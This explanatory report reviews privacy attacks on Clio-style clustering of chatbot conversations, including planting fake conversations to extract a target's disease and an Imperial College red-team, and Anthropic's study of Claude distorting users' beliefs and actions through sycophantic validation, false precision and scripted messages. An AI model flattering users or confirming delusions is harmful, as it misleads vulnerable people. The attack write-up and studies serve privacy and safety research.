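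A human reviewer might notice a description that gives one patient's age and symptoms. The team therefore also tested a version of the attack that disguises the leak as a harmless topic. With Claude, an attacker who knew five of a target's symptoms instead of one could extract the disease for 25% of targets, compared with 26% without the disguise.

The attack gets weaker as the number of conversations grows, because fewer targets end up in the same cluster as the fakes. With Claude and five known symptoms, the share of targets whose disease the attacker could extract fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. There were only 100 targets, so 2% is two artificial patients, and the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to 7%. Annamalai and colleagues argue that a few users would still be exposed among millions of conversations, but they did not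 test collections that large.

They recommend differential privacy, which adds noise to the results, instead of layered safeguards that only tend to work. When they attacked a simplified version of Urania, Google's differentially private alternative to Clio, the attack's share of correct answers with Claude fell from 100% to 48%. The noise sometimes added a disease to the description that nobody in the cluster had mentioned, so the attacker could no longer tell which answers to trust. The privacy setting was very loose (ε = 25), and at ε = 50 the attack on the Qwen version was still right every time. Peter Kairouz, one of the paper's three authors, also helped design Urania. They nevertheless concede that differential privacy removes a lot of detail, often most of all for unusual users.

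### What Anthropic counts as a privacy harm

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) announced in August the release of aggregate results from three studies designed by outside researchers, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The accompanying *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) set out a threat model, a statement of which attacks the published data should withstand.

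The threat model lists four harms:

- Identity linkage is connecting a particular person to their use of Claude, for example by showing that Nadia, the nurse from the earlier example, asked for a breakup text.
- Attribute disclosure is learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as the gambling debts of her partner Owen.
- Small-group disclosure is learning something about the members of a small, recognisable group, such as the nurses on one ward.
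- Organizational disclosure is linking an identifiable organisation to something it has not made public, such as a hospital's plan to close that ward.

Anthropic checks for these harms with three tests from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. The isolation test checks whether the data contains a combination of details that only one person has. The linkage test checks whether someone could match the data with information about the same person from another source. The inference test checks whether the data supports a specific conclusion about an individual. For example, if a cluster covered the staff of one small clinic and every conversation in it concerned a breakup, anyone who knew that Nadia was in the cluster would learn that she had discussed a breakup.

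Anthropic models the attacker on the "motivated intruder", the UK privacy regulator's term for a competent person who wants to identify somebody and will use any publicly available resource to do it. Anthropic assumes that the intruder also has the best AI models and knows exactly how the analysis works. The intruder can succeed without narrowing the data down to one person. Anthropic considers it far worse for an intruder to narrow a cluster down to twenty people if they want advice on ending a relationship than if they like swimming.

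Readers can sometimes work out a figure that Anthropic has withheld, but the company objects only if this exposes someone. For example, if 70% of the 100 conversations in a cluster show low frustration and 29% show medium, a reader can work out that the remaining one shows high frustration. In a study of regretted messages, the rare answer would usually be the sensitive one, so researchers may need to withhold or round the other figures too.

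The limit on the intruder's knowledge matters a great deal for studying both delusion and regretted messages. Anthropic assumes the intruder has access to anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain, such as news archives and social media posts. Anthropic does not include what Owen knows from receiving Nadia's text, or what a deluded user has told the relatives they accuse of a plot.

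### The red-team exercise at Imperial College London

Before publishing the results, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which studies privacy mainly from the attacker's point of view, to try to break the threat model. The lab had two weeks, all the cluster descriptions and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available on request. According to Anthropic, the lab could not re-identify any user and found no violation of the threat model.

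The attack did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. When many people use the same software tool with Claude, the tool's text appears in all their conversations, and distinctive phrases from it can end up in the cluster's description. The link did not reveal who the users were, so Anthropic did not treat it as a violation. The same could probably happen if members of an online group pasted the same text about a conspiracy into their chats. If the group was small and recognisable, the description would be a small-group disclosure.

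Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes "substantially", change how it generates descriptions, and run the lab's method on future releases. Higher minimums would also make planted conversations less effective. In the original design, the model that names a cluster reads only 50 of its summaries, so with a minimum of 500, the summary of the one real conversation would be among them at most one time in ten. But that minimum would also remove a cluster of 300 conversations about regretted breakup texts from the results.

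The exercise is good evidence that a stranger cannot identify users from these particular results. The studies mostly concerned how people work with Claude and feel while using it, whereas a study of delusions would produce more sensitive clusters. The lab also received finished results, so it could not add conversations.

### Would planted conversations work in a real study?

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. The company reveals the sampling window, the period from which it draws conversations, only after a study is over. An outsider would therefore have to plant conversations without knowing when to do it or what question the researchers were asking. Those conversations would have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and get past automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues assume that the target's conversation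 and enough of the fakes are already in the data.

Random sampling is the most important difference. Suppose a study draws one conversation in a thousand. An attacker who wants 50 fakes in the sample has to plant about 50,000, and Nadia's conversation still has only a one in a thousand chance of being sampled. Planting too many fakes also makes the naming model less likely to read the target's conversation. In a test with 100,000 chats and 1,000 fakes, the fakes landed in the same cluster as 9% of the targets when Claude ran the system. But the naming model would read only 50 of the 1,001 conversations in such a cluster, so the attacker's overall chance would be about 1 in 220 at best.

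Keeping the research question secret offers less protection. The attack targeted Clio's standard question about what the user wants, which many studies are likely to include. If a company published regular reports using the same questions, outsiders could predict the question and the timing. The researchers who design a study already know the question. Anthropic considers the possibility of a dishonest researcher and says its staff review every study and try it on public data first, but it does not discuss a researcher who also plants conversations.

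The review stage may also fail to catch leaks. The automated auditor missed every leak in the laboratory test, and nobody has tested whether human reviewers would catch the disguised version.

A study of delusions could also cluster far fewer conversations than it samples. Anthropic advises researchers studying harms either to allow "nothing notable" as an answer or to pick out the relevant conversations before clustering. If one in a thousand of 250,000 conversations were relevant, picking them out would leave only 250 to cluster. Annamalai and colleagues call studies of 1,000 or even 10,000 chats inherently unsafe. Sampling would still protect most users, but the many unrelated conversations that weakened the attack would be gone.

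The two sides also disagree about what counts as safe. Annamalai and colleagues consider it a serious breach if an attacker can extract even a few people's data with certainty. Anthropic weighs the attacker's effort against the likely reward. Anthropic's conclusion seems right for occasional studies that use large random samples and keep their timing secret, but it would not hold for a system that analysed every conversation continuously and published results as it went.

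In March 2026, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted wrote in *Research highlight* that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic did not share the results publicly, probably had reasonable data security, and analysed only a sample of the conversations. He criticised Anthropic's 2024 paper for presenting the design as private in itself without saying which attackers it was meant to stop. The August threat model addresses much of that criticism, but Anthropic published the results of these studies at the same time, so it could no longer rely on keeping them private.

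### Following the same people over time

An attacker might also try to combine the results of several studies. Anthropic says this would not work now, because each study uses a new random sample from a different period. But it would have to reconsider the risk if it ran several studies on one sample or supported longitudinal research, which follows the same people over time.

Suppose a study followed a million anonymous users and published each user's group every month, with 10,000 people in each group. If the groups were unrelated from month to month, about 100 users would share any given two-month sequence. Over three months there would be as many possible sequences as users, and about 37% of users would have a sequence no one else had. In reality people's interests persist, so most users would take longer to single out. But someone whose conversations moved from homework to secret messages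 and then to a plot by their family would stand out almost at once, even though each monthly group was large. A minimum group size would protect that person only if it applied to the whole sequence.

Research on location data shows how recognisable such sequences can be. The *News* page of Imperial's Computational Privacy Group describes a 2022 attack that correctly identified people 79% of the time in a dataset of half a million. The attack worked even with noise added to the data. The dataset contained records of individuals, so the figure does not apply to clusters of conversations.

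Delusions can develop over many separate chats, so a study that samples single conversations can't show whether a belief grew across those chats or existed before the person first used the chatbot. This is less of a problem for regretted messages, since the draft and the regret may appear in the same conversation.

Researchers could ask people's permission to follow them. In the privacy notice for its interview studies, Anthropic tells participants that it may analyse their answers from several studies together and combine them with aggregated summaries of their Claude usage. But people who are convinced that someone is watching them seem unlikely to sign up.

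The company could also follow users inside its own systems and publish only one figure, such as the number whose conversations became more delusional over three months. Each person could change that total by at most one, so adding a little noise would protect everyone's whole history. The company would still have to link each user's conversations, which Clio was designed to avoid, and the figure would not show how any of the delusions developed.

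## The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Clio for the first large study of these harms in real conversations, released in January 2026 and later published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message they regretted.

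### Screening and rating

Most of the sample had no bearing on either harm. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, for example. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, therefore first screened out conversations with almost no risk of distortion, such as purely technical ones. It also removed conversations in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers did not think Claude should empower those users. The second rule may have removed some serious cases, such as a user who believed in a plot and wanted to hurt the supposed plotters. The screening left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

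Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each remaining conversation's potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. It rated the four amplifying factors on the same scale. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. Finally, it summarised the relevant behaviour, and Clio clustered the summaries.

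Sharma and colleagues' instructions for rating a conversation's potential for distorted beliefs include examples. In one rated moderate, a user hears clicking from a smart TV and thinks the neighbour is spying through it, and Claude calls this "absolutely possible" and recommends unplugging the set. In one rated severe, a user claims to predict the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon and wants to invest their life savings, and Claude says the method could be "a genuine edge". Role-play does not count if the user knows it is role-play, and neither does using tarot cards as a prompt for reflection. Confident claims about what another person secretly feels do count, because Claude has no way of knowing. High stakes raise the rating, and persistent disagreement from the user lowers it.

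The rules for actions are less suited to catching regretted messages. Nadia, the nurse from the earlier example, asked Claude for one breakup text and regretted it the next morning. A moderate rating requires a user who regularly hands over significant decisions, so Opus might well rate her conversation as mild and never check it for regret. About one conversation in 47, or roughly 32,000 in the sample, received a mild rating for actions, and nobody knows how many of those ended in a regretted message.

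### How far the ratings agree with a person's

To test Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. The researchers had deliberately included many conversations that an earlier version of the software had marked as severe. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74.29% of the time and was within one level 96.29% of the time.

The second figure is lenient because the scale has only four levels. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe". The figure also includes as successes conversations that Opus called severe and the person called moderate, so it does little to support the published counts of severe cases. Exact matches are more informative, and they were less frequent for actions than for most of the other scales.

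In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening step wrongly discarded 12.07% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on any scale. These losses would make the published rates slightly too low.

The researchers had much less evidence for testing the search for harm that had actually happened. They adjusted the instructions until the model's classifications matched their own on a handful of known cases. They argue that a model prone to false alarms would have produced many when it scanned the larger collection those cases came from. This gives some reassurance about false alarms but none about missed cases, and even a very low rate of false alarms matters when the outcome is this rare.

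All these tests used conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Giving this feedback shares the conversation's text with Anthropic, so staff were allowed to read it. They could not read the ordinary conversations used for the main results, and the accuracy of the study's ratings on those conversations is untested.

### How common the patterns were

The figures for mild and moderate potential in this table come from a chart in Anthropic's plain-language account. The last column shows what share of all conversations had signs of actualized disempowerment.

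| What could be distorted | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The 95% confidence interval is 0.045% to 0.052% for distorted beliefs and 0.016% to 0.021% for distorted actions. These intervals are narrow because the sample is very large, but they account only for random sampling error, not for mistakes by the model that rated the conversations.

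Potential for distorted actions was the most common kind at the mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level, which requires a user to hand over many decisions in several areas of life. The severe rate is a poor guide to how many people regret a message, because someone can regret a message without handing over so many decisions. The sample also contained slightly more conversations with signs of distorted actions (about 270) than conversations with severe potential for them (about 250).

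About 720 conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. That is 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, compared with 2% for distorted actions. Many users who regret a message never come back to report it, so these figures don't show that false beliefs are five times as likely to do damage.

Rates varied widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of at least one kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. The chart in Anthropic's account shows about 9.5% for relationships. It also shows that signs of actual harm were most common in conversations about society and culture (0.65%), followed by relationships (0.57%). The overall rates are so low because personal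 topics are a small part of what people bring to Claude. A chatbot that people used mainly for companionship or advice could have much higher rates even if it behaved exactly like Claude.

The researchers applied the rates they measured to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. It would have about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, a news article about the study, presented these numbers as if they followed from ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The study did not measure ChatGPT, whose rates could be higher or lower. The figures also count conversations rather than people, so someone who discusses the same plot in a new conversation every evening for a week is counted seven times.

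### Vulnerability, attachment, dependence and authority

Severe vulnerability, meaning that a user is in an acute crisis or their safety is at risk, was the most common amplifying factor, occurring in about one conversation in 300. Many of these users had several problems at once, such as a bereavement, debts and an illness. Isolation and conflict with other people were the most frequent sources of vulnerability, followed by poor mental health. Most of these conversations did not mention self-harm, but in a notable share users expressed passive suicidal thoughts, such as wishing to be dead without planning anything. In one cluster, users in a suicidal crisis refused to contact a helpline or anyone they knew and would talk only to Claude. Sharma and colleagues argue that a chatbot should put such a person's immediate safety ahead of their autonomy.

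About one conversation in 1,200 showed severe attachment. Users most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist, and next most often as a romantic partner. Some kept files of shared memories and anniversaries to restore the same "partner" in each new chat. One conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence, meaning that the user seemed unable to get through the day without Claude. One cluster included people asking whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the moderately or severely dependent users had nobody else to turn to, or had rejected the people they could have turned to. Most had some human support, and Claude filled gaps in it.

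Authority projection, in which a user treats Claude as a superior, was the rarest factor at about one in 3,900. Most of these users addressed Claude as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" or treated it as a god. The software also flagged the reverse, where users made Claude call them master, and 15 to 20 cases where the word appeared in code comments. Anthropic's chart shows severe authority projection as more common than moderate, which is odd because more extreme cases should be rarer. Misread role-play and code may partly explain this.

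Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations where these factors were stronger. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, signs of actual harm were also more common, especially where users were attached to Claude or treated it as an authority.

Part of this pattern comes from overlap in the definitions. "I only trust your ethical guidance" fits the description of severe potential for distorted value judgments, and "you know better than me" fits that of moderate authority projection. The same model rated both from the same text, so a single remark could raise both ratings. This overlap is a weaker explanation for the link with vulnerability, because a bereavement is not a form of deference. The study also doesn't show whether vulnerable people are easier to mislead or bring Claude the kinds of questions it handles badly.

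Anthropic described the study in a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*. A reader asked whether the kinds of distortion tend to occur together, and suggested that this might affect the estimated rates. It doesn't affect the individual published rates, because the model rated each kind separately. But the rates can't be added up to give the share of conversations with any problem, since one conversation can count towards more than one rate.

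### Beliefs that escalate and scripts that repeat

To find out how the distortion happens, the researchers had Opus read the cluster descriptions and note what Claude and the users had done in each. They then weighted each pattern by the number of conversations in the cluster. The results are approximate, because if a description mentions escalation, every conversation in that cluster is counted as escalating, including any that did not.

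After sycophantic validation, the most common mechanism for distorted beliefs was false precision, in which Claude gave exact answers to questions nobody could answer, such as the percentage chance that an ex-partner would return. In one cluster, users asked what a glance, an emoji or the timing of a text meant, and Claude told them the other person was in love with them. In another, users who had noticed patterns in numbers came to believe, with Claude's encouragement, that they had solved famous problems in mathematics or physics.

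In most of these clusters, the user's claims escalated. A user would make a claim and ask Claude for its opinion, Claude would confirm the claim, and the user would treat the confirmation as evidence and make a larger claim. Some users also cited agreement from other chatbots as proof. Few tried to test what they had been told. A delusional spiral would look like this within one conversation, but the pattern doesn't show that Claude caused the belief. Some of these users may have arrived with an elaborate theory and revealed it a little at a time.

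Distorted actions usually followed a steadier course. Claude most often wrote a complete script, and personal relationships were the most common subject, ahead of careers and money. In one cluster, users asked Claude what to say before nearly every message to someone they were attracted to. Claude gave them the exact wording and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Each request was much like the one before, so the stakes did not necessarily rise, although a substantial minority of these conversations did escalate. Users also argued with Claude more often over scripts than over beliefs or moral verdicts, perhaps because people can tell when a sentence does not sound like them.

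Conversations about value judgments were similarly stable. Users asked Claude to judge the character of a partner, relative or colleague, and Claude called people "narcissistic" or "toxic" after hearing one side of the story. Users tended to ask for several verdicts on the same situation instead of developing a larger and larger theory.

Because users mostly asked for these verdicts and scripts, Anthropic concludes that Claude did not push them in any direction and that users gave up their judgment voluntarily. The Decoder described this as good news for the company. The claim that Claude did not push users is hard to reconcile with the clusters in which it told them to "do this now" or called a coincidence a "smoking gun". "Voluntarily" also seems too strong when a user is in a crisis and has nobody else to ask.

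### What users did next

Sharma and colleagues published one cluster of about 50 cases for each kind of harm they detected. These clusters are only examples, since the sample contained roughly 720 conversations with signs of distorted beliefs and 270 with signs of distorted actions.

In the first cluster, users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies or other distorted versions of reality. Some thought the police or intelligence services were watching them, and others thought a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some believed a person they were attracted to had hidden feelings for them, or that Claude was conscious and its maker was abusing it. They told Claude that it had opened their eyes or that the pieces of the puzzle were coming together. Then they acted on these beliefs, for example by confronting people or cancelling subscriptions. The consequences included lost money,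 legal trouble, isolation and damage to their health, but most users kept their beliefs.

In the second cluster, Claude had drafted messages or coached users in writing them, and the users had sent them to family members, ex-partners or people they were attracted to. Many users regretted it immediately, and some said it had felt like playing somebody else's game. Recipients blocked or rejected them, and quarrels got worse. Some users cried or blamed themselves, and others blamed Claude.

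The second cluster is more convincing evidence of harm because the users themselves judged that something had gone wrong. A rejection still does not prove that the draft was bad, since the recipient might have reacted the same way to a message the user had written. The first cluster depends on a language model's judgment that the users' beliefs were false. That judgment is safe when a user believes a dead person is stalking them, but much less safe when the belief concerns property fraud or a love interest's feelings. The study does not show how many of the 50 cases were of each type, and it contains no diagnoses, so the number of people with clinical delusions is unknown.

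No conversation in the main sample showed signs that a user's value judgments had actually been distorted. The researchers do not conclude that this never happens. A person whose values have shifted under someone else's influence may think they simply changed their mind, or may take years to notice.

### What the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings show

A single week of data can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period. It keeps user-rated conversations longer, so the researchers applied the same classifiers to a sample of more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

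Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10% of rated conversations. Signs of actual harm also increased that summer, then fell towards the end of the year. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the increase built up over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump.

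A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, because rates also went up within the riskiest topics. Signs of vulnerability increased too, which could mean that users had become more willing to confide in Claude, or that more vulnerable people had started to rate their conversations.

The rise could also be a side effect of better models. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 rated conversations have the potential for distortion and 400 are complaints about wrong answers. If a new model halves the complaints and nothing else changes, those 40 make up 5% of the remaining 800 conversations, up from 4%. The same could happen within a single topic, so the rise within the riskiest topics does not rule this out. Sharma and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, and the data do not establish that Claude became more harmful.

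Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did those with the same potential for distorted value judgments or actions. This suggests that users don't find such exchanges unpleasant, at least at the time. It does not show that they would have disliked a more careful answer, because they weren't offered one. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, which may have contained plenty of good advice.

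Among conversations with signs of actual harm, approval was above average for false beliefs and below average for distorted actions, but this contrast is partly a result of the method. The software identified distorted actions largely from expressions of regret, and people who regret something are likely to press thumbs-down. It identified false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that are likely to press thumbs-up.

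Approval was also below average where value judgments had actually become distorted. That result probably rests on very few conversations, because the researchers found no clear examples of such distortion while developing the test for it.

### Does training reward these replies?

Training on human approval can reward flattery, so it might also reward disempowering replies. Developers often train a chatbot to write replies that score well on a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people would prefer. The researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would encourage disempowering ones.

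The researchers needed conversations in which a bad reply was likely. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 artificial conversations, each ending with a user who wanted a claim confirmed or a decision made. Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to behave badly, wrote ten replies to each. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that produced the most disempowering replies.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360, without instructions to behave badly, and Opus marked which ones were disempowering. A reply that simply told the user what is right would count as disempowering, while one that helped them work out their own values would not. The preference model selected the reply it scored highest from increasingly large sets, up to all 32. Larger sets reveal more about the model's preferences, because a model that consistently favoured either disempowering or acceptable replies would need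 only one of that kind in the set to select it.

Among the replies the real preference model scored highest, the share that were disempowering stayed about the same regardless of how many candidates it scored. Training on its scores would therefore be unlikely to make the problem much worse, but would not fix it either. The thumbs-up ratings might suggest a worse result. Anthropic's efforts to make the preference model reward honesty may have offset some of its tendency to reward flattery.

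Opus's inconsistent marking is a serious weakness of the test. When the researchers checked its decisions, they found replies that it had marked differently for no apparent reason. In other cases, two replies gave identical advice, but Opus marked only the one without a phrase such as "but you know best" as disempowering. Such random errors make good and bad replies harder to tell apart, so the test could have missed a weak preference in either direction. The test also covered only one preference model, on prompts chosen to be difficult, and developers now train chatbots in other ways as well.

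### Harm or ordinary advice?

Much of what the study counts is close to the advice people get from friends. One commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage* pointed out that a chatbot can give good advice that slowly weakens a person's habit of thinking for themselves. The commenter wondered whether such cases might even be the majority, and how anyone would decide if they were helpful overall. The commenter also asked whether a rate as low as one in a thousand could consist entirely of false alarms. A test on 50 conversations is too small to settle that.

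Sharma and colleagues partly address this by telling the model to rate a conversation "none" if Claude helps users clarify their goals and leaves the decision to them. But their mild category includes a user who asks "should I send this now?", which is surely an ordinary request for advice.

The moderate category is mixed. In one of its clusters for distorted actions, users had Claude write whole news articles for social media and wanted them to get past AI detectors. Readers might have reason to object, but there is no sign that the articles went against the users' own values. In another cluster, Claude told users with great certainty that their spouses were abusive, though hearing only one side gave it no basis for such certainty. Yet some of those spouses probably were abusive, and the users may have been safer for hearing it.

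Across the sample, moderate ratings outnumbered severe ones by more than ten to one. The 8% figure for relationships therefore mostly measures how often Claude gave confident verdicts or complete scripts to people who relied on them. It does not mean that 8% of people who asked about a relationship came to harm. Severe ratings and signs of actual harm are closer to what most people would call harm, but their numbers are also the smallest and the most affected by rating errors.

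A third commenter asked why the researchers had treated coding help as harmless. The researchers had excluded it because they thought it had almost no bearing on disempowerment. The exclusion is debatable in principle, since a programmer may wrongly believe that Claude's code is secure, but it hardly affects the study of delusion or regretted messages.

### The price of privacy

Some of the study's weaknesses have nothing to do with privacy. It covers one company's chatbot, and other chatbots behave differently and attract different users. The researchers have published their rating instructions so that other companies can run the same analysis. The test of the ratings was also small. Users had already shared the conversations in it with Anthropic, so more people could have rated more of them without intruding on anyone else.

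Other weaknesses result directly from protecting users. The researchers could not follow anyone from one chat to the next. During development, they also noticed that cluster descriptions were not always faithful to the conversations, and that ratings and descriptions sometimes seemed to contradict each other. With ordinary conversations, they could not open the transcript to settle such a contradiction. Because Anthropic does not keep those conversations for long, the evidence of a trend comes entirely from people who chose to press a button. Keeping everything for years would have given better evidence, but it would also have exposed intimate conversations to theft or court orders.

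In return, no researcher read an ordinary user's conversation, and the paper reports on groups. The protection is good but has a gap. Sharma and colleagues call the quotations illustrative in one place but elsewhere promise only that there are no "extended verbatim quotes", so some of the short phrases may be users' exact words. Several are very specific, including remarks apparently made by children in violent homes. One description contains an unusual invented name for an AI character, although the model in Clio is instructed to leave out proper nouns. A stranger could probably do nothing with that name, but the user who invented it would recognise it, and so might anyone who had seen the chats.

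## Other company data and how far the percentages can be trusted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), released three months before the Claude study, estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's rates, because OpenAI counted users per week and Anthropic counted conversations. Both companies also use software to find very rare cases, and if that software wrongly flags even one in a thousand harmless conversations, most of the cases it finds can be false alarms.

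### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI gave each estimate as a share of users and as a share of messages.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

One person can show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. The suicide figures also use two definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

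ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.07% of them would be 560,000 people. OpenAI did not diagnose these people, and some were surely ill before they used ChatGPT. The estimate also does not account for ChatGPT's replies, so a user whom ChatGPT urged to see a doctor counts the same as one whose fears it confirmed.

The estimate may also leave out some people with delusions. In its written guide for recognising such conversations, OpenAI classes isolated delusions as less severe than psychosis or mania, and it does not say whether the 0.07% includes them. If it doesn't, a user who wrongly believes they have solved a famous physics problem but has no other symptoms would not be counted. OpenAI gave no figure for regretted messages.

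OpenAI discloses little about its method. It says outside clinicians reviewed its definitions, but not how many conversations it analysed, how often its software was wrong, or how many messages must be flagged before it counts a user. It reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether the users were ill. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that later ones may not be comparable.

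OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rates. By September the number had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a test of how well chatbots reply in conversations about mental health. Emergencies make up 28.3% of the test's 1,215 synthetic conversations, but that share is not an estimate of prevalence. The test's designers warn that its mix of topics does not match how often those topics come up in ChatGPT, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports. If the 0.07% rate has not changed since October 2025, it would amount to 700,000 people a week among a billion users.

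### Users, messages and conversations

One of OpenAI's two figures for psychosis or mania is seven times the other, although both describe the same people. They would be consistent if, for example, an affected user sent five flagged messages a week and the average user sent 35 messages in total. A newspaper could quote either figure accurately, but its readers would get a very different impression of how common the problem is depending on which it chose.

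Anthropic's rates use a third unit, the conversation. To convert them into a share of users, suppose that every conversation has the same chance p of showing the outcome, regardless of what happened in the others. The chance that a user has n conversations without the outcome is (1 − p)^n, so the share of users with at least one affected conversation is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the Claude study, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. For someone with 20 conversations a week, the formula gives a weekly chance of at least one such conversation of 1 − (1 − 0.00048)^20, or about 0.96%. That is almost 14 times OpenAI's 0.07%.

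But one person's conversations are not independent, so assuming they are gives nearly the highest possible estimate of the share of users affected. Someone who believes in a plot one day probably still believes in it the next, and may mention it in every chat. If each affected user mentioned it in all 20 conversations, only 0.048% of users would be affected, which is less than OpenAI's figure. If they mentioned it in five on average, the share would be about 0.19%.

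Assuming independence is more reasonable for regretted messages, because few people regret one every day. The rate for distorted actions was 0.018% of conversations, which the formula converts to 0.36% of users a week.

The figure of 20 conversations is only an illustration, and knowing the true average would not solve the problem. Heavy users contribute more conversations to a random sample, so one person with 100 conversations a week affects the rate as much as 100 people with one each. If heavy users are more likely to be in a delusional spiral, the rate per conversation will exaggerate the risk to a typical user.

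Converting a weekly rate into a yearly one is just as hard. OpenAI's weekly 0.07% becomes 0.07% of users over a year if the same people are affected every week, but about 3.6% if a new random set of users is affected each week.

The two companies also defined the problem differently. OpenAI looked for signs of illness in the user, while Sharma and colleagues looked for distortion of the user's beliefs, judgments or actions. Someone with mania who gets a careful answer could count in OpenAI's estimate but not in Anthropic's. If a chatbot convinces a healthy user that a colleague is secretly in love with them, that user could count in Anthropic's estimate but not in OpenAI's. Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* ignored this difference and reported that one in 1,300 Claude conversations "led to reality distortion", although that rate measures only the potential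 for distorted beliefs.

### Why a small error rate matters so much

OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose a company has one million conversations, of which 500 show a particular harm. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the real cases, and a specificity of 99.9%, meaning it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other conversations. The classifier will find 450 of the 500 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, will be only 31%, and the company will report a rate of 0.145% when the true rate is 0.05%.

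If the company knows how often its classifier is wrong, it can correct the rate. The apparent rate is made up of the real cases that the classifier catches and its false alarms:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.0005, which is correct. But the correction works only if the company knows the specificity almost exactly. The table shows the results if the company assumes a different rate of false alarms.

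| Assumed rate of false alarms | Corrected estimate per million conversations |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 1,060 |
| 0.10% (the true rate) | 500 |
| 0.14% | about 60 |
| 0.15% | less than zero |

To measure the false alarm rate to within 0.02 percentage points, staff would have to read almost 100,000 harmless conversations. They could read far fewer by sampling the flagged conversations instead. If they read 200 and found 62 real cases, they could estimate that the classifier had found between 360 and 540 in total. However, those 200 would include some of the most intimate conversations the company holds.

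Finding the cases the classifier missed is harder still. In the example, there are 50 of these among almost a million unflagged conversations, or one in 20,000. Staff would have to read roughly 200,000 randomly chosen conversations to find ten.

Companies can avoid some of this intrusion by testing classifiers on conversations that users have chosen to share. For its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic used conversations that users had sent in with feedback or bug reports. Sharma and colleagues tested theirs on conversations that users had rated. But a classifier that rarely makes mistakes on shared conversations could make more on ordinary ones, for instance if people seldom share their role-play.

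The published rates limit how common false alarms can be. Sharma and colleagues' software found signs that a user had acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, so it can't have raised false alarms in much more than one conversation in 2,000. Even with so few false alarms, every reported case could be false. This is unlikely, because the software looked for such signs only in conversations it had already rated moderate or severe. But the researchers' tests were too small to rule out that, say, half the cases were false.

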